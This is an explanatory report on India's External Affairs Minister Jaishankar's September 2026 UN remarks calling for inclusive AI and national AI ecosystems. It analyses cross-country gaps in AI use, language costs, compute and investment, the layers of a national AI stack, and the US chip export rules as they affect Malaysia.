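# Jaishankar's call at the UN in September 2026 for inclusive AI and national AI ecosystems

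## What Jaishankar said at the UN in September 2026

In September 2026, S. Jaishankar, India's External Affairs Minister, spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) to several audiences at the United Nations in New York. He argued that AI must not open new divides between countries and that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem, with its own models. He said developing countries should share the tools they build, and governments should reduce the risks of AI while using it. He also promised that AI would be part of India's partnerships with other developing countries.

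### The minister, the forum and the terms

Jaishankar, a career diplomat, was ambassador to China and to the United States and then foreign secretary, the top post in the Indian diplomatic service, before Prime Minister Narendra Modi brought him into the cabinet in 2019. His ministry conducts India's foreign relations, while the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology handles AI policy at home. He is therefore better placed to say what India wants from other countries than to promise them chips or money.

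The most prominent of his audiences was the General Debate, the yearly series of national speeches at the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat. It is a debate mostly in name. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers read prepared statements one after another, and the series ends without a vote or a binding text. News On AIR's *EAM S Jaishankar to address annual high-level session of UNGA* (2026) gave the dates as 22 to 28 September, with India's slot on the 26th. ("EAM", in Indian headlines, stands for External Affairs Minister.)

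A speech in the General Debate creates no obligation for other countries, though in principle it can create one for the speaker's own. In the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, one of which the French foreign minister had made in the General Assembly. But the Court looked for a clear intention to take on an obligation, and Jaishankar's remarks on AI showed nothing close to that intention. Their force is political, because other governments can learn from them what India will ask for when a text is being negotiated.

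The Global South, for which India claims to speak, is a loose political grouping of developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. An AI divide is a gap between countries in access to AI, the ability to build it, or the gains from it. A country whose citizens all use a chatbot that a foreign company built and profits from may have closed the gap in access but not the other two. A national AI ecosystem consists of the chips, data centres, power, data, models, applications, skilled people and rules through which a country builds and uses AI.

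A model is a program that developers train on large amounts of data so that it can answer questions, translate or write code. Training and running models takes compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that other people can download, run and adapt because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This matters for Jaishankar's claim because a country that speaks of its "own models" may mean models it trained from scratch or a foreign open-weight model it adapted to its own languages.

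### Three occasions

News summaries have combined remarks that Jaishankar made on separate occasions to different audiences. On Tuesday 22 September he chaired the High-Level Meeting of Like-Minded Global South Countries and Friends, which India convened alongside the General Assembly. He gave the warning about divides at this meeting. The Hindustan Times headline, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026), reports it without quotation marks, so it is safer to treat the phrase as a paraphrase than as his exact words.

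AI was one of many issues Jaishankar raised that day. His main complaint, as reported in The New Indian Express' *‘Global South in front row of global crisis, back row of decision-making’* (2026), was that institutions from another era still reflect that era's distribution of power. He told the meeting that when the world needed multilateralism, it had "witnessed its dismantling". He asked the countries present to cooperate on energy, food, trade, connectivity, climate and emerging technologies, and to reject chokepoints in supply chains or finance.

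*EAM Jaishankar calls for strengthening Global South solidarity to face crises* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, quotes Jaishankar as saying that AI must remain "human-centric" and that members of the Global South should share "indigenous-developed tools and frameworks" with one another. IANS places both requests under a broader suggestion that the Global South should depend less on the North for technology. The proposal to share tools is the more concrete of the two, because governments of every kind call their AI policy human-centric and he offered no test for whether a policy is.

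Jaishankar's language about risk comes from a separate session on AI and maritime security that he co-chaired with the Greek foreign minister, George Gerapetritis. IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026), published on 26 September, quotes his post on X about the need to "anticipate its consequences and mitigate its risks".

On Saturday 26 September, he gave India's speech in the General Debate and asserted each nation's right to shape its AI ecosystem. His audience was the whole UN membership, including the countries whose companies make the chips and frontier models. He had made his earlier appeal to share tools to a friendly group that India had assembled.

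### The AI passages of the General Debate speech

The news agency ANI transcribed these passages at length in *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026), published by webindia123. Its wording of the central sentence matches that in IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). The match is reassuring because reports of the speech differ in places. IANS quotes his closing words from Gandhi as "Peace is the way", while the UN's own news service has "Peace is the path". The UN summary, published by Global Issues as *Countries far from conflict paying the price for wars not their own* (2026), does not mention AI. AI took up a few sentences of a speech about war, terrorism, trade and the reform of international institutions, but the Indian agencies put it in their headlines.

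Jaishankar began with the benefits of AI. He said that it was central to current global conversations, that India had hosted the AI Impact Summit in February, and that his government expected the technology to empower people, make economies richer and help with "population-scale problem solving". That last phrase has its background in what Indian officials call digital public infrastructure, the shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which public and private services run. India has built these over the past fifteen years or so, and more than a billion people hold a number under the identity system. Officials who think in these terms judge a technology by whether it reaches hundreds of millions of people cheaply. By that measure, an AI system that gives farmers usable advice in many languages may count for more than one that tops a benchmark. The phrase is about using AI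 and doesn't address who should build it.

Jaishankar said India believes in "the right of each nation, to shape its eco-system". He said nations would do so by developing their own models and deployment strategies, in line with their goals and priorities.

"Right" here could mean only that every nation is free to build and deploy AI as it sees fit, without interference from others. Few governments would dispute that as a general principle, and no treaty forbids India from training a model. It could also have a stronger meaning, that other countries are obliged not to withhold the chips, models or markets a nation needs to have an AI ecosystem at all. Jaishankar did not say which he meant. Elsewhere in the speech he complained of "market denial", which fits the stronger meaning, but he was talking about industry in general.

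The right belongs to the nation, which in practice means its government. The sentence does not mention citizens or companies, nor does it mention linguistic minorities inside a country, who may find the national model as foreign as an American one. The only standard Jaishankar gave for a national strategy is the nation's own goals, and he did not make the right subject to outside limits such as safety testing or human rights. That does not mean India rejects such limits, since he spoke of risk in other settings that same week.

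Some of the reporting went further than he did. IANS used the phrase "national control" in one headline, and its *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) referred to "sovereign" models. Neither "control" nor "sovereign" appears in the sentences about AI that ANI transcribed. The words are a fair guess at what he meant, but AI sovereignty is a more demanding idea than a right to shape an ecosystem. It is the degree to which a state can decide how people build and use AI on its territory without another state or a foreign firm being able to stop it, so a country can have the right to shape its ecosystem and still have very little sovereignty.

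He then promised that AI would be "very much part of our partnership agenda" with the Global South. The closest he came to quantifying this was citing India's record of 600 major development projects in 78 countries, which IANS's *EAM Jaishankar warns of Global South's '4F crisis'* (2026) lists as covering infrastructure, manufacturing, agriculture, information technology and training. He did not say how many of these projects, if any, involve AI.

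In a different passage, Jaishankar warned that technology that should have brought hope had become "a source of anxiety", and that misuse of AI was "sharpening bias, and diluting mutual respect". He probably used "bias" to mean prejudice between peoples, since he paired it with respect and went on to speak about culture and heritage. His General Debate speech the year before had also asked for narratives free of prejudice. An AI researcher would take the word to mean that a model treats groups of people unequally, for instance because its training data covered some of them badly. The word "misuse" places the fault with whoever uses the system, so it doesn't cover an AI system that causes harm nobody intended, which is the main worry of many people who study frontier models.

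### The argument around them

Jaishankar voiced this anxiety at the end of a list of the Global South's troubles. The list began with what he called a "4F crisis" of food, fuel, fertilizer and finance. He said a severe El Niño, fertilizer shortages and obstacles to moving grain were making it worse, and that progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, was under pressure. He then said "non-market practices and market denial" were undermining the Global South's right to industrialize. Diplomats usually use "non-market practices" to mean state subsidies and the cheap exports that follow, most often China's. "Market denial" suggests tariffs and other barriers, like those he complained about in 2025. He did not name a country in connection with either.

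In the speech, Jaishankar claimed two rights, one to industrialize and one to shape an AI ecosystem, on much the same reasoning. Countries that came late to manufacturing found that others had already taken the profitable positions, and they do not want this to happen again with AI. At the meeting on 22 September, he had made the point about trade, asking for practices that strengthen production in the Global South and do not leave its members "mere consumers". The AI claim can be read as an old argument about development applied to a new industry. It has the same limitation, because a right to industrialize has never by itself given a country capital, engineers or buyers.

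A second argument concerns security of supply. According to the UN summary, Jaishankar told the Assembly that "everything is being weaponized", from finance and market access to supply chains and technology, and that countries were responding by reducing their exposure and diversifying. A government that accepts this has a reason to want its own models even when foreign ones are better and cheaper, because a foreign supplier, or that supplier's government, could cut off its access.

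Jaishankar also set his call in the context of a changing world order. "We are now well on our way towards a multipolar world," IANS quotes him as saying. He said the order of 1945 was giving way to new realities and that large parts of humanity were no longer willing to stay outside the discussion. India has long sought a permanent seat on the Security Council, and the argument that each nation should make its own decisions about AI fits with the argument that more nations should have a say in world affairs. But a multipolar world would not necessarily let every nation decide about AI for itself, because it has only a handful of poles. India, with its population and software industry, can reasonably expect to be one of them, but most of the countries it hopes to lead cannot. Having several strong AI powers may give a small state a better choice of suppliers without giving it an ecosystem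 of its own.

### What was new

India's Permanent Mission to the UN had set out much of the position beforehand. Its *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, which looks ahead to the opening of the session on 8 September, lists AI among the country's overall priorities and ties it to an approach called MANAV. The word means "human" in Hindi, and the letters stand for Moral and Ethical Systems, Accountable Governance, National Sovereignty, Accessible and Inclusive, and Valid and Legitimate. Modi had presented MANAV at the February summit, according to the mission's *India UN Brief July 2026* (2026).

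The priorities paper lists MANAV's five principles without explaining or ranking them, which matters when they conflict. For example, if a government used an AI model in its welfare system and refused to let outsiders examine it, the government could cite MANAV's principle of national sovereignty, while its critics could cite the principle of accountable governance.

The same paper commits India to advocate the "primacy of Member States" in shaping an AI framework. The setting is two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in 2027. Primacy presumably means that governments, rather than companies, experts or UN officials, should have the leading say there. The phrase now applies to the whole "AI framework", whereas a year earlier the Permanent Mission of India to the UN used it more narrowly in *India's priorities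 paper for UNGA 80*, to secure a broad choice of experts for the scientific panel. The 2025 paper also did not mention MANAV or include AI in its list of overall priorities.

Jaishankar's own language changed more. In his *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar at the General Debate* (2025), he gave AI three sentences, saying that it held particular promise for development, that India would harness it responsibly for human welfare, and that inclusion and impact would be the watchwords of the coming summit. He did not mention a right or national models. He did name self-reliance, meaning developing one's own capabilities, as one of three concepts guiding India, with manufacturing, space, pharmaceuticals and digital applications as the examples. In 2026 he in effect applied that Indian principle to AI and offered it to every country. Even the mission's 2026 paper had mentioned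 only "local AI innovations and applications". Calling for countries to have their "own models" goes further, because a local application can run on someone else's model.

The change at the Global South meeting was smaller. In *Remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar at High Level Meeting* (2025), he suggested that members "discuss the promise" of new technologies, especially AI, while in 2026 the proposal was that they share tools. But he had already proposed in 2025 that members offer each other their particular strengths, including digital capabilities, so the idea of sharing came before its application to AI. The 2025 speech to the General Assembly claimed more than 600 major projects in 78 countries, the same figures as a year later.

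He returned to the subject in October, according to Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster NDTV. He called for inclusiveness in AI and said that the technology was hard to compare even with nuclear technology, given its many applications and the number of people it will affect. On 3 December he told the Global Technology Summit that AI would reshape the global order, and that this made both national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). His mention of partnerships counts against reading the September speech as a call for self-sufficiency.

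### What the statements lack

None of the September statements includes funding or a deadline. Jaishankar did not propose a new institution for sharing AI tools or name an existing one. On climate, at the same meeting on 22 September, he cited two existing bodies that India helped to found, the International Solar Alliance and the Coalition for Disaster Resilient Infrastructure. The priorities paper describes a 150 million dollar development fund that India has set up with the UN and a portfolio of about 93 projects in 66 countries, but lists no part of either as reserved for AI.

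Ministers seldom announce budgets in the General Debate, so the absence of one there is weak evidence that no plan exists. The absence is more telling at the Global South meeting, because India convened and chaired it and could have brought a proposal. Other speakers were also more specific in the same few minutes at the podium. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, told the Assembly that the Global South could not simply become "a destination for data centres", and he named the water, energy and land that such centres consume.

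Jaishankar's most consequential omission was a definition of "ecosystem". He mentioned models and deployment strategies but not chips, data centres, electricity, data or engineers. A government could therefore say it had exercised the right he described whether it rented foreign chips to run a foreign open-weight model, lightly adapted to its national language, or built every layer at home at perhaps a thousand times the cost.

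## How AI can widen the gap between countries

Jaishankar warned against new divides but did not explain how AI would create them. The fullest account is *The Next Great Divergence*, a report published in December 2025 by the UN Development Programme (UNDP) office for Asia and the Pacific. Its title refers to the nineteenth century, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. UNDP argues that in 1800 most countries were poor and there was "almost no income gap" between regions, but by 1900 people in the industrial powers had far higher incomes and longer lives. UNDP fears that AI could cause a similar split, because countries are starting with very different levels of connectivity, skills and compute.

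The comparison explains the worry better than it supports a forecast. Anyone with a phone and a connection can use an AI model running on another continent, but steam engines could not be used remotely. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for the region, was also cautious about forecasts. His slides on the same argument, *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), began with a "humility check" that recalled Thomas Edison's prediction that film would make books obsolete.

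The gaps between countries in using AI, being able to build it and gaining from it economically need not grow or shrink together. American companies build many of the frontier models, but the United States ranks 21st in the share of people who use AI. A country could gain a great deal from models it did not build, just as many countries gained from electricity without making turbines.

### Who uses AI

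The broadest country figures on use come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in a given period. Microsoft takes anonymised data from its own software and scales it up to the whole country, correcting for other companies' devices, mobile phones and internet access (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). The estimates cover 147 economies, and use rises strongly with GDP.

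By this measure, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last row of the table comes from that article, and the other rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference in points | North divided by South |
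|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but use has grown at about the same rate in the North and the South, by roughly a quarter since the first half of 2025. The South also has more users. The figures imply that only about a fifth of working-age people live in the North, so the South has gained roughly two new users for each one in the North. UNDP likewise places nearly 70% of AI's 1.2 billion users in developing countries.

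The gap in percentage points also normally grows early in a technology's spread. Adoption rises first in the leading countries, and the gap shrinks once they have few non-users left, as happened with mobile phones. Whether the gap in AI use shrinks too depends on what is holding the South back. Microsoft points to electricity, which reaches 98.1% of people in the North and 88.9% in the South, and to internet access, at 90.1% and 65.7%. Basic digital skills show a similar gap, at 70.1% and 48.2%.

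The existing gap in internet access accounts for roughly half of the gap in AI use, based on dividing AI use by internet access. About 31% of people online in the North use AI, compared with 23% in the South, so the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.3. However, some of this result comes from Microsoft's method, which already corrects for internet access.

AI use also varies widely between countries within such large groups. In the first quarter of 2026 it reached 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4% in Singapore and 31.3% in the United States. In India it was 15.7% in the second half of 2025, up from 14.2% in the first half, according to *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption* (2026). UNDP puts use at close to 5% in many low-income countries.

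Microsoft's data may be skewed, partly because it covers Windows computers better than phones. In much of the Global South people go online only by phone, so the estimates there depend heavily on the correction. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The more serious problem is that the measure counts someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months the same as a programmer who runs several AI agents all day.

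Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, measures the volume of use instead. Its Economic Index of September 2025 divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means use in proportion to that population. The United States scored 3.62 and India 0.27, a ratio of about 13. In Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025, the ratio between the two countries was 1.8.

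Some of that difference is probably real, because Americans who use AI may use much more of it. Some of it arises because Anthropic's data covers only Claude, which is popular with programmers and businesses. An Indian who uses only ChatGPT or Gemini does not appear in the data. The index also leaves out countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, including China. NL4WorldBank's *From predictions to practice* (2026) puts use in middle-income countries at about a quarter of the high-income level, which falls between the two companies' figures.

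Businesses show a smaller gap. Among formal firms, roughly 23% in India and 43% in the United States say they use AI in some way, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026), though the two countries are further apart on advanced uses. Most Indian workers are outside formal firms, so the gap between the two economies as a whole is probably larger.

### What a language costs

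Developers usually charge for a model by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The program that splits text into tokens learns them from a collection of text that contains a lot of English, so a common English word may be a single token while a Hindi word may take several. If a text needs twice as many tokens in an Indian language as in English, the same service costs twice as much.

When OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, it reported that a short greeting took 24 tokens in English, 31 in Hindi and 45 in Telugu, a language of southern India. The ratio to English, *k*, was therefore about 1.3 for Hindi and 1.9 for Telugu. With the company's previous tokeniser, the greeting had taken 27 tokens in English, 90 in Hindi and 159 in Telugu, so *k* was 3.3 for Hindi and 5.9 for Telugu. One greeting is a tiny sample, and OpenAI was using it to advertise an improvement, so *k* may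 well be higher for a legal form or a school lesson.

A tutoring service that writes a student about 2,000 words a day would produce roughly a million English tokens a year. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at 10 dollars per million output tokens. Prices differ between models and have changed since, but the ratios below would be the same at any price. GDP per person, used here as a stand-in for average income, was about 86,000 dollars in the United States and 2,700 dollars in India in 2024.

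| Student | *k* | Cost in a year | Share of GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 1.0 | $10 | 0.01% |
| India, English | 1.0 | $10 | 0.37% |
| India, Hindi | 1.3 | $13 | 0.48% |
| India, Telugu | 1.9 | $19 | 0.69% |
| India, Hindi, with the older tokeniser | 3.3 | $33 | 1.2% |

Relative to income, the service costs the Hindi-speaking student about 41 times as much as the American. Income alone accounts for a factor of 32, and language multiplies that by 1.3. With the older tokeniser, the service would have cost the Hindi-speaking student more than 100 times as much. The language penalty was serious a few years ago, at least for Hindi, but a foreign company removed most of it by building a better tokeniser. An Indian model with a perfect tokeniser would still cost the student 32 times as much relative to income, unless it was also cheaper to run.

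Many people never see these prices because they use free chatbots. The developer bears the cost of free use and may limit it. Costs also fall on Indian companies that pay for a foreign model in dollars and charge their customers in rupees.

Even if the price per sentence falls, the quality of a model's output in a language depends partly on how much text in that language it was trained on, and the supply is very uneven. In Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on, more than 40% of pages are in English and only about 0.2% are in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. Models are weaker in languages with few web pages, so speakers of those languages have less reason to use AI or to write in their own language online.

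Recent evidence suggests that developers can break this circle for large languages. Microsoft reports that the gap between Japanese and English on a widely used test of general knowledge fell from 20 points with GPT-3.5 to 9 points with GPT-4o, and that on a harder test GPT-5 came within two points. The share of people using AI in Japan rose by 34% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Microsoft attributes much of the rise to the models' better Japanese. But Japan also has a vast body of digitised writing, fast internet and wealth, so its experience is a poor guide to smaller Indian languages. The multilingual version of the general-knowledge test covers Hindi and Bengali but not the other 20 languages listed in India's constitution.

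### Who can build AI

Training a frontier model takes so much compute that only a few companies can pay for it. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins at Oxford mapped the GPUs that cloud companies rent out in each country, because a state with the chips on its territory is better placed to impose its rules on AI. A later study of AI compute sovereignty, by researchers at Oxford and Aalto University, examines how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. It covers nine cloud providers with about 70% of the global market.

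The study reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found AI data centres in just 33 countries, with only a handful each in Africa and South America. Nearly all of the centres run on one company's chips. According to the World Bank, Sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region, has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's facilities are ready for AI. Unreliable power makes this hard to change, since a data centre that needs its own generators during blackouts has higher costs than a competitor on a stable grid.

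The Oxford method covers only computers that anyone can rent, so these maps omit the private clusters where leading companies train their own models, government supercomputers and smaller national providers. Because of the private clusters, compute is probably more concentrated than the maps show. However, a company in Kenya can rent GPUs in Finland, so a country without a data centre still has access to compute as long as it can pay and the host country permits it.

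A country can also host data centres without controlling them. Britain hosts a lot of compute, but foreign cloud providers own and operate most of it, according to Amro Awad of Oxford, quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*. Counting data centres would place Britain among the countries that have compute but miss its dependence on foreign providers. Most developing countries that attract foreign data centres will be in the same position.

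Investment in AI is at least as concentrated as compute. The United States received 70% of private investment in AI in 2023, according to a summary of UN Trade and Development's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* by Next IAS, an Indian coaching company. The Stanford AI Index put American private investment at 109 billion dollars in 2024, against 9 billion in China. These figures understate China's position because they leave out state funding and large companies' spending from their own profits. They also count investment by the country where a company has its headquarters, which may not be where it spends the money.

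The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, shows a similar pattern across frontier technologies. China and the United States together produce about a third of the peer-reviewed articles on these technologies and two thirds of the patents. UNCTAD also calculates that 100 companies make over 40% of the world's business investment in research and development, but that figure covers every industry, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular.

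Skilled people tend to move to where there is more money. A researcher who wants to work on frontier models has to go where the compute is, and the country that paid for the degree loses a teacher and a possible company founder. The American think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2019, nearly all of those whose first degree was from India were working abroad. By 2022, about a fifth had stayed in India. Because the study covers only researchers with conference papers, it can't show how many ordinary engineers leave, or how many return with experience and capital.

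### Where the gains go

Suppose an Indian hospital pays a foreign company for a system that reads X-rays. The hospital and its patients get faster diagnoses, while the fee leaves the country. If the seller has no real competitor, it can charge nearly as much as the system is worth, and most of the gain goes abroad. But if several companies offer similar systems, the price falls towards the cost of running them, and most of the gain stays in India. Competition among suppliers therefore matters more than who owns the model.

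To illustrate the fear of concentrated profits, UNCTAD (2025) notes that Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft were each worth over 3 trillion dollars at the end of 2024, comparable to the GDP of Africa. The comparison does not measure the gains from AI, because a company's market value reflects all the future profits investors expect, whereas GDP is one year's output, and Apple earns most of its money from phones. Profits may also be a small part of the total gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century, while the rest went mostly to consumers. That average might not apply to an industry with a few very large sellers.

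AI also brings countries gains and losses through jobs. Workers in high-income countries are more than three times as likely to have jobs exposed to automation by generative AI as workers in low- and middle-income countries, according to World Bank findings in Roy (2026), *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*. This could disrupt rich countries more, or help them grow faster because they have more office work for AI to speed up. India faces an extra risk because it sells software and office services to foreign companies. If an American bank automates work it now buys from Bengaluru, the bank saves money and the jobs disappear in India. So far, though, the World Bank finds that South Asian sectors exposed to AI are attracting more international partnerships.

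### The case that AI will narrow the gaps

The World Bank argues in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. It reasons that poor countries are short of expertise and AI can supply some of it cheaply, so a district with one doctor gains more from a competent diagnostic tool than a city with hundreds. The bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes "small AI" that works through text messages, voice calls and basic phones, and lists uses in medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning. On this view, countries do not need to build the largest models, but they must adapt the tools they import to local languages and data.

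The proviso is the weak point, because about 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline and governments have already spent decades trying to provide electricity and skills. The prediction of a century of progress in a decade is therefore best read as what AI might do in countries that have already solved much of this problem.

The speed of AI's spread is stronger evidence, because it has already happened. AI reached more than 1.2 billion people in under three years, faster than the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. It spread quickly because people already had the networks and devices it needs, and it has slowed where they don't. Price also affects adoption. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a free chatbot and open-weight models, and in *Global AI adoption in 2025*, Microsoft estimated that its use in Africa was two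 to four times as high as in other regions. Open-weight models also narrow the gap in countries' ability to build AI, since a university can adapt one to a local language without training a model from scratch, although it will still depend on whoever releases the next one.

Some studies of workers also support the optimists. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learned from past conversations and in effect passed the best agents' habits to the rest.

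That result is weak evidence about countries, because the less skilled agents worked in an office with power, broadband, training and a company that had already paid for the system. An experiment that gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp had nearly the opposite result. Stronger businesses did better with the adviser and weaker ones did worse, possibly because the weaker ones asked for help with harder problems or could not tell good advice from bad. AI seems to help the less skilled most when somebody else has chosen the task and checked that the tool suits it.

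### Which gaps are widening

The gap in AI use between countries is widening in percentage points but is nearly constant as a ratio. AI in widely spoken languages is quickly getting cheaper and better, which should help narrow the gap, but people without electricity or internet access will not benefit. The gap in heavy use by professionals may be growing faster than the gap in the share of people who use AI at all, but there is too little public data to tell.

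The ability to build AI is the most unequal of the three, but nobody has published a series that measures it the same way each year. The gap is probably widening at the frontier, where each generation of models has needed more money and compute, and narrowing for countries that only want to adapt an open-weight model. Nobody has good figures for the economic gains, even for a single year. Measuring them would require data on what each country pays for AI, what its firms and households save, and which jobs it loses, and national statistics rarely separate AI from other software and services.

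The evidence therefore supports Jaishankar's warning more strongly on who builds AI than on who uses it. Much of the gap in use comes from older gaps in electricity, internet access and income, which a government could reduce without training its own models. The case for national models depends mainly on other reasons, such as serving neglected languages and avoiding dependence on a supplier that may raise its prices or cut off access.

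## What a national AI ecosystem consists of and what it costs

A national AI ecosystem has roughly eight layers, and no country controls all of them. The table is a rough guide to what a middle-income country such as Malaysia or Brazil could own and who could cut off its access to the rest.

| Layer | Who controls it worldwide | What a middle-income country can own | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
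| Power | National utilities and governments | Most of it | Suppliers of fuel and grid equipment |
| Chips | American designers, above all Nvidia, and the Taiwanese company that makes most of their chips | Chips it has bought, but not the means to make them | The US government |
| Data centres and cloud | Mostly American companies | Land, buildings and perhaps a public cluster | The operator or its home government |
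| Data | Large web companies, and anyone able to copy the public web | Public records, archives and recordings in local languages | Hardly anyone, once the country holds a copy |
| Models | American and Chinese companies | An adapted or mid-sized model | The developer, if it runs the model; nobody, if the country has downloaded it |
| Applications | Thousands of companies | Most local ones | The supplier of the model underneath |
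| People | Employers with the best pay and the most compute | Universities and a small body of specialists | Foreign employers, by hiring them |
| Rules | Each government at home, though US export law reaches abroad | Nearly all of its own law | Trading partners, by attaching conditions to chips or markets |

Chips are the hardest layer for a country to own. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed "sovereign AI" projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* covers 184 of them up to June 2026 and finds that Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The real share is probably higher, because some projects have not disclosed which chips they use. American companies take part in about half of all national projects.

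The United States depends on other countries too. Its chip designers need factories in Taiwan and machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's hold on critical raw materials, magnets and batteries. But Taiwan, the Netherlands and China each have something they could withhold from the United States in return, and few middle-income countries do.

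Power is easier for a country to own, but it is expensive at scale. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) collects estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, needs 130 to 180 megawatts and costs 3 to 5 billion dollars. Kenya is using its geothermal power to attract a data-centre campus with foreign partners. This gives Kenya something to sell, but the campus's hardware and platforms will still be foreign.

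A public cluster in a middle-income country is usually far smaller. The University of Cape Town is building one for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million and hopes to serve 300 users by its third year. At the prices above, the whole grant would buy roughly 80 to 140 GPUs.

Data is probably the most neglected layer. Only one in five governments in the index backs a project with an explicit data component, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), while infrastructure made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026. These priorities seem wrong for a country whose languages have little text online. Foreign companies will sell it chips but have little reason to record its dialects or digitise its court records.

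Countries may be finding it easier to keep skilled people. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. Some who would once have moved there may have gone to other rich countries instead, so the figure doesn't show that poorer countries are keeping their graduates.

A government makes its own rules but can give up some of that control in a deal with another country. The United Arab Emirates secured an agreement with the United States on a vast AI campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

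### Hosting data centres and controlling them

The foreign minister of Malaysia, already a leading location for data centres, warned that the Global South could not settle for being a "destination for data centres" while others made the decisions about AI. IANS reported that he wanted developing countries to be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets".

Malaysia has attracted nearly 100 billion dollars of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that the country has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That is more than the peak demand of Peninsular Malaysia in 2024. Much of the 23,500 megawatts is probably electricity that operators have reserved but do not yet use.

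Malaysia controls little of this, as the US government showed in November 2026. The US had barred Chinese companies from importing advanced chips since 2022, and some had rented them in Southeast Asian data centres instead. The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get round the ban.

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a US licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. They also need one to send these chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

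"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the regulation's measure of total processing performance. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips, fewer than South Korea used to train the national model described below. The control also covers later changes of use, so a Malaysian company that bought its chips outright would still need American permission to start renting that many to a Chinese customer.

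Under the exemption for American companies, an American cloud provider can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence as long as the exporter reports the shipment, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. This makes it easier for Malaysia to host foreign-owned equipment than to own the equipment itself, which is the outcome Malaysia's foreign minister warned against.

Malaysia has mostly complied. Its trade minister told data-centre operators to follow the rule, and when Washington blacklisted a Singapore-based chip company and six related firms, the ministry sent operators instructions not to host or serve them. Even before the rule came out, bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

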